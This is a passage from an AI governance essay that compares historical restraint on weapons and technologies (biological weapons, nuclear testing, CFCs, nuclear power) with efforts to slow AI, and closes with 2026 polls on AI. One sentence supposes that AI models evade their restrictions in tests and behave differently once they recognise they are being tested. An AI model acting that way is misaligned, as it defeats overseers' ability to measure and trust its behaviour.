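The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted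 the programme's existence in 1992.

Imperiale and Casadevall, who don't discuss the Soviet programme, find it reassuring that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. This is good evidence of a norm against using such weapons, but weaker evidence that the treaty created the norm, since few states had used them before 1975 either.

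Soviet cheating did the United States little harm, because American security never depended on Soviet compliance. Amodei thinks countries can sign this kind of agreement without perfect inspection, since a cheater gains too little to threaten anyone's survival. A cheater could gain much more from a secret project to build superintelligence. The Soviet case also shows how long a large programme can stay hidden when its equipment has innocent uses and no one has the right to inspect it.

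### Cloning and edited embryos

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child, and no credible evidence has emerged in the nearly thirty years since that anyone has done it. Grace counts cloning among the valuable technologies that countries have avoided, but they had little reason to fear that a rival would get ahead. As the founders of Mechanize argue, any competitive advantage from cloning would take decades to appear. Cloned animals also often die before or soon after birth, so the first clinic to try it with humans could expect babies to die or be disabled.

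Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. It became much easier after scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. *Trust in Science* notes that the debate then developed much as it had in the 1970s, with informal talks among scientists, a published call for a ban on certain uses, and a larger conference. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

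In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A few scientists abroad had known something of his plans, but none had warned about them publicly. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The scientists' agreement held for about three years before one small team broke it with equipment that many fertility clinics could buy. No rush of imitators followed, probably in part because of the punishment and the lack of any obvious reward for being second.

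The agreement survived the violation because the harm was limited to a few children. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that stops most plants prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a rule that stopped nine projects out of ten would not be enough.

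### Keeping the atomic bomb secret

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of restraint, because governments thought these weapons could decide a war. According to AI Impacts, the physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, foresaw its use in explosives, and by 1936 had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. After German chemists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, Szilard asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission. A French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published its results in April 1939, and the effort collapsed.

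Withholding fission research worked better once the war had begun. Grace describes an arrangement in which a journal checked a paper and recorded its date but withheld the details until later. This removed much of the competitive pressure to publish, because physicists could stay silent without losing credit for a discovery to a rival. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

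Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that Grace, in a separate study, judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best. Ord is more sceptical. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so he thinks a leading AI developer would be wrong to assume that it could keep its methods secret and take its time over safety at the end. Szilard was also trying to slow down only Germany's work on the bomb, and he helped start the American project.

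### The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The American negotiator Bernard Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

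Researchers have drawn two lessons from this failure. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. A shock like Hiroshima can make such proposals possible for a while. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in her review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that a rival is unlikely to think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. China has made much the same complaint about Amodei's plan, which would deny it chips while it was being asked to cooperate.

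The Soviet test led some American officials to demand a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the government not to rush to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to promise not to build one either. They thought this promise would need no inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a test from a distance.

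President Harry Truman overruled them in January 1950. At the final meeting, which reportedly lasted seven minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had tested a comparable design by 1955.

The hydrogen bomb is the best historical case for the view that competition determines the course of technology. The scientists who knew most about the weapon opposed it, and no one had yet worked out how to build one, but the restraint still lasted only a few months. However, the American government never proposed to Moscow the suggested promise not to develop the weapon, so we can't be certain it would have failed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint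 as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead anyway.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has done much better. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that those members don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

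In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Only nine have them today. Governments pursued or considered somewhere between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for only part of this restraint, since many of these countries had an ally with nuclear weapons or gave up under pressure from a superpower. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

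According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's weapons and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. It mainly restrained countries that were behind, while the leading countries kept building, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Public alarm played a larger role in limits on the leading countries, such as the 1963 ban on all but underground nuclear tests.

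Under a similar agreement on AI, the United States and China would prevent other countries from building the most capable systems while continuing to build their own. This may be easier to negotiate than a joint slowdown, but it would do little to address the concerns of anyone who thinks the two countries' own systems are the main danger.

Many critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading because AI is useful throughout the economy, private companies build it, and no disaster like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid plans that have already failed, and reminds them that serious governments once discussed giving up control of their most powerful weapon. This argument is persuasive as long as nobody treats the Non-Proliferation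 Treaty as a template for AI.

### Technologies that nobody built

A handful of famous cases can't show how often restraint succeeds. Maas has tried to collect the less famous ones, and he described his list as having about 160 candidates, many of which needed proper study. The candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft, "death dust" weapons that would have spread radioactive material, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, also drew up plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but no one built it.

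Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they forget the weapons that were planned but never built. When they learn of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked. Some decisions to hold back also left no public record.

It is just as easy to mistake an abandoned technology for a case of restraint. Governments and companies abandon most ideas because they cost too much or don't work, and a list of abandoned technologies will include many of these. Maas's essay, for example, attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain it at least as well. He acknowledges that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases, and political infighting others. He says concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure was the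 real reason in only "a few cases".

An invented example shows how much the two mistakes can distort estimates of restraint. Suppose inventors proposed 100 dangerous technologies, of which 80 were valuable and 20 were useless. Governments built 60 of the valuable ones and dropped everything else. The true rate of restraint is 20 out of the 80 valuable technologies, or 25 percent. A historian who knows about every project but can't tell why governments dropped some of them will count 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. A historian who understands the reasons but has records of only a quarter of the dropped projects will count 5 out of 65, or about 8 percent. Restraint can therefore look common or rare in the same history, and nobody knows the real numbers.

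One way to reduce the second mistake is to look only at technologies that somebody clearly had good reason to want. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists such cases, three of which its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
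| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents and local opposition |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

These estimates are rough, but even the smallest is a large sum. AI Impacts draws several lessons from the cases. A small scientific community can hold back a technology for decades if its members consider the subject disreputable. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Ethics boards and regulators tend towards caution because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely thank them for approving something useful. Limits on using a technology also slow its development, since engineers learn by building.

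AI Impacts also identifies the main weakness of its evidence, which is that it's often unclear who could have collected the money. A cooler planet would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them for it. Nuclear power saves lives by reducing air pollution, but the plant's owner earns nothing from that. If nobody could have captured the trillions, giving them up didn't require anyone to resist a financial temptation. AI companies charge their customers directly, so the temptation to continue is much stronger.

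### Which conditions hold for AI

The agreements that lasted had several conditions in common, though none of them had all of these:

| Condition | Asilomar rules | Biological weapons treaty | Ban on cloning babies | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule gains little | Partly | Yes, for nuclear powers | Yes | For states with a nuclear ally | No |
| Few can break it | Yes, at first | No | No | Yes | Yes, for now |
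| Others can see a violation | Partly | No | Eventually | Often | Large sites only |
| Someone can punish it | Funders | Hardly | Courts | Major powers | Governments, if they choose |
| The rule survives one violation | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far | Perhaps not |

AI development is somewhat easier to restrain because the largest data centres are about as conspicuous as uranium enrichment plants and only a few companies can afford them. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who thinks AI agreements could be about as easy to verify as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the verification methods early. But as the cost of a given capability falls, development becomes less visible and more developers can afford it.

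Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases in which private actors restrained themselves with little help from government. Such efforts were more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported them, and the government seemed ready to step in otherwise. Several of these conditions held in AI by late 2026. AI accidents had made the risks salient, famous scientists had warned of them, and some legislators wanted to step in. But journals can't hold back a company that doesn't need to publish, and no funder has the power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists.

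The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were abandoned is commercial value. Maas notes that it was easier to abandon a technology that needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, could earn nothing until it flew. AI companies earn money from each new model that helps pay for the next one, so investors don't have to wait for superintelligence to get a return. Maas also thinks AI lacks many of the features that have allowed countries to jointly ban weapons. He still wants legal scholars to study restraint as a backup, because it has often worked better than people at the time expected.

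But the value of a technology depends partly on what people believe about it. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 because his advisers had concluded that they were of little use to the United States, though the weapons were as deadly as before. AI assistants will stay valuable whatever anyone believes about superintelligence. But if the American and Chinese governments became convinced that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, they would see it as even less useful than a biological weapon that infects the army using it. Truman's advisers never thought that about the hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be terrible for whichever country didn't have one.

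## When public alarm changed the course of a technology

Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb with almost no public debate. The tests were harder to keep out of public view because they scattered radioactive dust over foreign fishermen and, before long, over American farmland. The protests that followed are probably the best-known case of public fear helping to limit a technology. Later campaigns opposed nuclear missiles, the gases in spray cans, nuclear power and fossil fuels, with very different results.

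### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In 1954 ash from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles away, and one of them died. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, began to turn up in wheat and milk in 1959. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health. But its own studies raised doubts about strontium in food (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

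The body stores strontium in bones and teeth, as it does calcium. In December 1958 a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that teeth from local children born in 1963 contained, on average, about 50 times as much strontium-90 as teeth from those born in 1950. The survey measured exposure, not illness, and nobody could identify a particular child whom fallout had killed, but parents could understand the result without knowing any physics.

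The baby tooth survey probably did more to win support for the test ban treaty than to start the negotiations. The Missouri Encyclopedia lists the survey among the probable reasons why President Eisenhower suspended testing, but he announced the suspension in August 1958, before anyone had collected a tooth. The survey had a better chance of influencing President Kennedy. Its results went to his science adviser, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, and in July 1963 Kennedy spoke of children "with cancer in their bones", but he was already seeking a test ban by then. A St. Louis doctor also presented the findings to the Senate when it was considering the treaty.

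The main American campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement asking all countries to stop testing immediately. By late 1959, Boyer reports, 77 percent of Americans wanted the suspension of testing to continue. Foreign opinion also mattered to Eisenhower, who had complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". When the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in March 1958, he came under heavy pressure to do the same, though the Pentagon and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing.

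The suspension lasted from late 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy waited about eight months before testing in the atmosphere too, a delay that History News Network attributes to renewed protest at home. Public alarm had delayed testing, but it could not keep one side from testing while the other did.

Negotiators disagreed for years about inspections. In 1958, scientists from both sides had agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to examine suspicious tremors. It eventually asked for eight to ten visits a year and might have accepted as few as five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. In the end the negotiators banned tests in the atmosphere, in space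 and under water, but not underground.

In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister offered a ban on atmospheric tests with no inspections, and Moscow turned it down, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. People feared fallout in both 1961 and 1963, so fear alone can't explain why Khrushchev accepted roughly the same offer in 1963. In between, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the Soviet quarrel with China had grown much worse.

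Campaigners also helped in a less public way. In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes how Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, twice visited Khrushchev with messages from Kennedy. Cousins then persuaded Kennedy to give the conciliatory speech that restarted the talks, and wrote a draft of it. After the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, Cousins organised the campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

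The test ban treaty might have happened even without public alarm. Declassified records collected by Burr and Montford show that Kennedy also strongly wanted to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. The Soviet government had the same worry about West Germany. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) credits protesters with making testing the first priority in arms control, rather than with the treaty itself. Eisenhower was open to arms control but had wanted to start elsewhere. Knopf finds that protesters had little influence on the details once serious talks began.

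Without public alarm about fallout, Kennedy would probably still have wanted a test ban to hold back China's nuclear program. But some of his advisers doubted that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would do this, since a new nuclear power could test underground. Fallout gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 anyway.

The treaty reduced fallout, which was what the public most wanted. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within about four years. But Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though the earlier period includes the suspension. France and China, which hadn't signed, kept testing in the atmosphere. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". According to the Nuclear Museum, however,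 the historian Richard Rhodes thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat by making tests more expensive.

Public concern then collapsed. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16 percent did. A student peace group whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates attracted only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Boyer thinks concern fell because the treaty looked like progress, the weapons had gone out of sight, and strategy had become too technical for most people to follow. The superpowers had stopped the tests that left measurable fallout in milk, and the movement against the remaining nuclear danger fell apart.

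### The nuclear freeze

Nuclear fear returned when relations between the superpowers worsened at the end of the 1970s. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that both countries stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters could understand this "freeze" without knowing the differences between missiles. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on the freeze approved it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. On the same day, the country elected Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up.

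People learned about the danger partly from doctors, who toured the country describing what a nuclear war would do, and partly from some officials in the new administration, who talked loosely about fighting one. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. The protests in Western Europe were even fiercer, because the United States planned to put new missiles there in late 1983.

Wittner draws on interviews with Reagan's officials in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* to argue that they took public alarm about nuclear weapons very seriously. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, feared for the 1984 election and told officials to make four public appearances each within thirty days. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The pressure also changed what the administration did, since Congress funded only 50 of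 the 200 MX missiles he wanted, and senators made their support for even those depend on a real effort at arms control.

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its intermediate-range missiles and the United States would not deploy its own. That night an American official told a European campaigner that "we got the idea from your banners". Some of Reagan's officials later said they had expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and thought a refusal would calm the public while the deployment went ahead. The Soviet Union did refuse, and the American missiles arrived in late 1983 despite the protests.

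Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, offered a separate treaty on these missiles in February 1987, dropping his demand that the United States also limit its planned missile defences. The Reagan administration had been publicly asking for such a treaty for years, and the secretary of state, George Shultz, thought backing out would be "political dynamite". Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, which lasted until 2019.

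George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that the administration hadn't listened to the freeze movement and that American strength had forced the Soviet Union to disarm. Former Soviet leaders deny that. A more serious rival explanation is that Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and was willing to admit inspectors. Earlier Soviet leaders had turned down much the same deal.

Wittner answers that Gorbachev was responding to the protests too. According to notes from a Politburo meeting, he told colleagues that the offer would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Matthew Evangelista's book on links between activists and Soviet officials, credits these contacts with some of Gorbachev's other proposals. This is decent evidence, though a leader who wants to make a concession for economic reasons might also cite world opinion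 to justify it.

Knopf credits the freeze movement with less than Wittner does. He concludes that the freeze never became policy but made the administration negotiate with the Soviets earlier than it had intended. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also found statistically that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. There were few such decisions, so the statistics are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with his case studies. The INF Treaty seems to have needed both public pressure in the West, which helped produce the offer, and a different kind of Soviet leader, who eventually accepted it.

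### What "The Day After" did

On 20 November 1983 more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. David Craig, who has written a book about the film, said in GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that historians credit it with reversing Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

Reagan had watched it at Camp David six weeks earlier. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda, and he planned to use it to argue for the policies he already had. In the same entry, he described a briefing on America's nuclear war plans as "a most sobering experience" and wondered how to reassure the Soviet government that nobody meant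 to attack it.

The film can't have started Reagan's turn, because his language had begun to soften in April 1982. Jack Matlock, who wrote Reagan's notably conciliatory speech of January 1984, recalled being recruited some months before it because the president had already decided to negotiate. Beth Fischer, the scholar who did most to date the change to that winter, counts the film as one of three shocks, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*. The others were the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. A historian interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 Years On* also considers the film one factor among many.

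*The Day After* had even less effect on the public. *Before and After The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports national telephone surveys taken before and after the broadcast that evening. Viewers' opinions on armaments and nuclear war barely moved, and the one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. A survey on the same night would miss any slower effect, and Craig points out that most people already favoured disarmament. Still, 80 million people saw the danger about as vividly as television could show it, and no new movement followed.

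Knopf distinguishes factual learning, in which people learn what nuclear weapons do, from inferential learning, in which they learn what policy ought to follow. Freeze supporters and Reagan could watch the same film, accept the same facts and reach opposite conclusions about whether to build more missiles.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Most people who heard this on the news couldn't have explained the chemistry, but they understood that deodorant sprays might give people cancer, and many switched to roll-ons. Manufacturers also had a financial reason to switch, because other propellants were cheaper. One large manufacturer dropped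 CFCs in 1975, and the American government banned them in most sprays in 1978.

Interest then faded, while the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected new rules. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and satellite images of the "hole" spread around the world.

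DuPont changed sides in 1986 and supported international limits. It believed it could make substitutes if regulation ensured that customers would pay for them, and it feared American rules that wouldn't bind its foreign competitors. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty gave poorer countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out, and every country has joined. A United Nations scientific panel expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

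The public's contribution is clearest in the 1970s, when shoppers gave up aerosol sprays before any law required it. It is less clear in the 1987 negotiations, because scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and the negotiators relied mainly on older predictions about the ozone layer as a whole. The American government also had a selfish reason to act. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country joined, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If those figures were even roughly right, the United States was better off making the cuts whatever its rivals did, so the problem of trust that dominates nuclear and AI negotiations hardly arose.

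### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power could appeal to the same fear of radiation, and accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 seemed to prove them right. In the United States, their influence is hard to separate from economics. Utilities had cancelled many reactors before Three Mile Island because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. But public pressure also brought stricter rules, which raised costs further.

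Austria is a cleaner case. In a November 1978 referendum, 50.5 percent of voters opposed opening the finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never produced any power. Cost can't explain the result, because the country had already paid for the plant, though some people may have voted against the chancellor, who had staked his reputation on a yes. Germany is another case. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of German reactors in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident. The last reactors closed in 2023.

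These campaigns are among the clearest cases of public alarm changing the course of a technology, but they probably harmed public health. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closures had led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power. Such deaths get less public attention than the Chernobyl disaster because they are scattered and anonymous.

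France's nuclear programme shows that public alarm needs a way to influence government. France also had large protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died, but its centralised state and national electricity company still built more than 50 reactors.

A campaign against AI could misfire in a similar way. If voters in one country blocked data centres because those were the visible part of the industry, companies might move their training runs to a country with weaker safeguards.

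### Climate change

Public awareness of climate change has not been enough to make governments deal with it. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the United States Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun. The next year, 63 percent of Americans said in a Gallup poll that they worried about it a great deal or a fair amount, and in 1992 governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous warming. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

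Worry about the climate has rarely decided how people vote. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that Americans ranked climate change 17th out of 21 national priorities. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and for a long time nothing else could replace them at a similar price. Their producers were much larger than the CFC industry and fought hard against limits. American senators also objected to the United States acting before its rivals. In 1997 they voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries such as China.

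Public concern about climate change has had some success. Concerned voters helped governments in Germany and elsewhere justify subsidies for solar power, and the subsidies created a market large enough for manufacturers to cut their costs. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s, and many countries that would not have accepted expensive energy for the sake of the climate now build solar farms because solar power is cheap.

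### What the movements asked for and what they got

| Case | What campaigners wanted | What they got | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | An end to all tests | An end to most tests that spread fallout | Underground tests |
| Nuclear freeze | No new nuclear weapons on either side | Earlier arms talks, then the removal of one class of missile | Modernisation of other nuclear weapons |
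| CFCs | A ban | A near-total phase-out | Refrigerators and sprays, with other chemicals |
| Nuclear power | No nuclear plants | Closures in a few countries, fewer new plants in others | Nuclear power elsewhere |
| Climate change | Rapid cuts in fossil fuels | Pledges, subsidies and cheaper clean energy | Rising emissions |

Only the campaign against CFCs came close to ending what it opposed, and people still had refrigerators afterwards. The other campaigns limited or redirected a technology. This record favours managing the pace of AI over stopping it, but a ban on superintelligence that left other AI alone would also be a partial limit, similar to a ban on only the nuclear tests that spread fallout.

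### Whether AI meets the same conditions

People reacted most strongly to harm they could measure or picture, such as strontium in a child's tooth or a hole in the ozone layer. The dangers of AI only partly fit this pattern. The break-ins of 2026 were real, but nobody can directly measure the risk of extinction and track it from year to year. The nearest equivalent might be how often new models evade their restrictions in independent tests, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Measurement alone also isn't enough, as shown by carbon dioxide, which scientists have tracked in the air continuously since 1958.

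The successful demands were also specific. "Stop testing" was short enough for a banner, and anyone with the right instruments could tell whether a government had complied. "Ban superintelligence" is just as short, but Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. A register of AI chips would be much easier to check, but it's hard to imagine a million people marching for one. Keeping the most advanced models off the internet during training, which companies have already done, comes closest to being both easy to campaign for and easy to check.

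Giving up CFCs was cheap because substitutes existed, and the superpowers could give up atmospheric nuclear tests because they could test underground. Advanced AI has substitutes for some purposes, such as the specialised medical systems that Grace suggests. But a less capable model is not an adequate substitute if a company could lose its customers to a competitor with a better one, or if an army fears its enemy will have the better one. In this respect AI looks more like fossil fuels, which are also hard to replace, than like CFCs.

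Kennedy wanted a test ban, and Reagan turned out to dislike nuclear weapons more than his officials did. Trump, by contrast, has rejected a slowdown in AI. But Reagan looked just as unpromising in 1981, and Knopf sees some evidence that the freeze movement helped bring out Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. Several heads of AI companies say they would welcome a slower pace, though they want their rivals to slow down too. That goes further than DuPont did before 1986.

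Both nuclear treaties needed a willing rival. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean. Knopf likewise argues that countries cooperate more readily when their leaders have drawn the same lessons from a danger. Soviet citizens couldn't organise a freeze campaign, so the pressure on Moscow came through scientists, private go-betweens such as Cousins, and opinion abroad. Chinese citizens can't freely campaign against their government's AI policy either, so an American movement that wanted a joint slowdown would probably need to reach Beijing through similar channels.

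## What the public believes about AI, and what learning of the danger changes

An American campaign for a joint slowdown would start with most of the public already thinking AI is moving too fast. In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,549 adult citizens on 9–11 May, 71 percent said AI was advancing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was right, and 2 percent said it was too slow. Half were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, and a quarter were optimistic.

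### Many expect disaster, but few make it a priority

Far fewer people treat AI as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of those voters, 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

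From these figures, we can estimate that about one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters. Both fractions are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but voters who think AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than others to make it a priority.

Some of these voters may not have meant it, since it is easy to tick "likely" in an online survey. Others may think no politician can do anything about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Other surveys fit his explanation. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Nearly half thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society,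 but only a quarter thought it would be that risky for themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of those with a job worried about losing their own.

AI also ranks low when people can name more issues. In *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked people for five priorities for the president and Congress instead of two, which gives lesser issues more chance to appear. But according to *Navigator Update 6.3.26* (2026), Americans considered the "weaponization" of government a higher priority than Iran, foreign affairs and AI combined.

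Priorities can change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans. Most of these surveys ended before OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, so they don't measure how the accidents of 2026 affected opinion.

Public opposition to data centres was already growing much faster than opposition to AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, which could be chance, and expectations about AI's overall impact hardly changed.

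### How wording and sponsors affect the answers

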